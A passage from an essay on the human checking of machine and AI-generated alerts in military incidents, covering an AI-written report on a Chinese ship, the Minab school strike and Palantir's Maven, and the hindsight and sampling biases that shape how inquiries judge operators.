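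Waiting would probably have done little harm, because a cargo ship is slow and easy to follow, and US forces could still have boarded it after taking a few hours to check the source. Boarding a Chinese vessel by mistake could have led to a fight between two nuclear powers. The late check prevented that, but nobody has explained publicly what prompted it. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. Ynetnews adds that the US military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it. Until it does, commanders may act on a similar report without checking it.

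### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the same war, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that outdated data in the targeting system was the likely cause. Citing the Los Angeles Times, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found two main failures. The military had missed an analyst's note that the building was a school, and its systems did not share information with each other.

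AI's role in selecting the school is not publicly known. The US military used the Maven Smart System, command software made by Palantir, to coordinate strikes on 1,000 targets that day. Outsiders cannot tell whether Maven's users trusted it too much without knowing what it recommended and what they saw. A careful officer who checked the recommendation against the same outdated data would also have approved it.

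Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. This should help if newer information is in a system that Maven can search, but not if it is in a note in a database that Maven cannot reach, which may have been the problem at Minab.

### What cases cannot show

In several of these incidents, a short check could have exposed the mistake.

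| Incident | Time to decide | A check that could have exposed the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| USS Stark | About two minutes after the first launch | Looking at the warning screen |
| USS Vincennes | About four minutes | Comparing two altitude readings |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About one minute | Waiting briefly for the system to reclassify the aircraft |
| USS Gettysburg | One or two minutes | Asking the carrier whether its jets were coming in to land |
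| Chinese ship | Long enough for aircraft to take off | Comparing the report with the cargo manifest |

The Gettysburg's captain could have asked a dozen questions in that minute, and only hindsight shows which one mattered. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know how an event ended overestimate how predictable it was. Investigators reviewing the recordings already know that the contact was a friendly jet, so they readily notice every sign of a friendly jet and see the signs of a missile as excuses.

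One way to test a finding is to ask whether it would still hold if the outcome had been different. If the Gettysburg's first contact had been a missile, the Navy might well have praised the captain for firing so quickly, but it would still have been wrong to leave the IFF failures unreported or omit them from the shift handover. The same applies to the silenced alarm on the Stark and the missing label on the AI-written report. Findings like these are safer to learn from than a verdict on one person's judgement in a particular minute.

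Inquiries also make bad judgments about alerts look more common than they are. Suppose the ships in a region dismiss 2,000 alerts in a year, and three of those alerts turn out to be real attacks. Investigators will open three files, each about a crew that ignored a correct warning. Someone who reads only those files is likely to conclude that crews should stop dismissing alerts, although 1,997 of the 2,000 dismissals were correct. The three attacks may still justify a stricter rule, but that depends on what responding to the other 1,997 alerts would have involved, which the files do not record.

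Correct dismissals of alerts become known only in exceptional circumstances. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that a computer warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on as a real attack. His decision became famous because the alternative might have led to nuclear war. A sergeant who correctly ignores a trace alarm on a pickup is unlikely to appear in a history book. Even in the Gettysburg case, which was investigated, correct restraint received little attention. The ship also tracked a third friendly jet that night and did not fire at it, but the published accounts give this only a sentence or two and don't explain what stopped the crew.

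Wrong attacks can also go unrecorded. When a missile hits an allied aircraft, the victims' own side knows at once and demands an explanation. If the patrol leader orders fire into the courtyard and kills a farmer, the unit may report a dead gunman, and the alert will then count as correct. Friendly-fire inquiries are therefore little help in estimating how often soldiers kill civilians in response to machine-generated alerts. Minab drew investigators because so many children died in a building that was easy to identify as a school.

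An army could partly correct for these gaps by reviewing a random sample of alerts, including ones that people dismissed and ones they acted on without any known mistake. Reviewers should first see only what the operator could see, and write down what they would have done before learning what the alert turned out to be.
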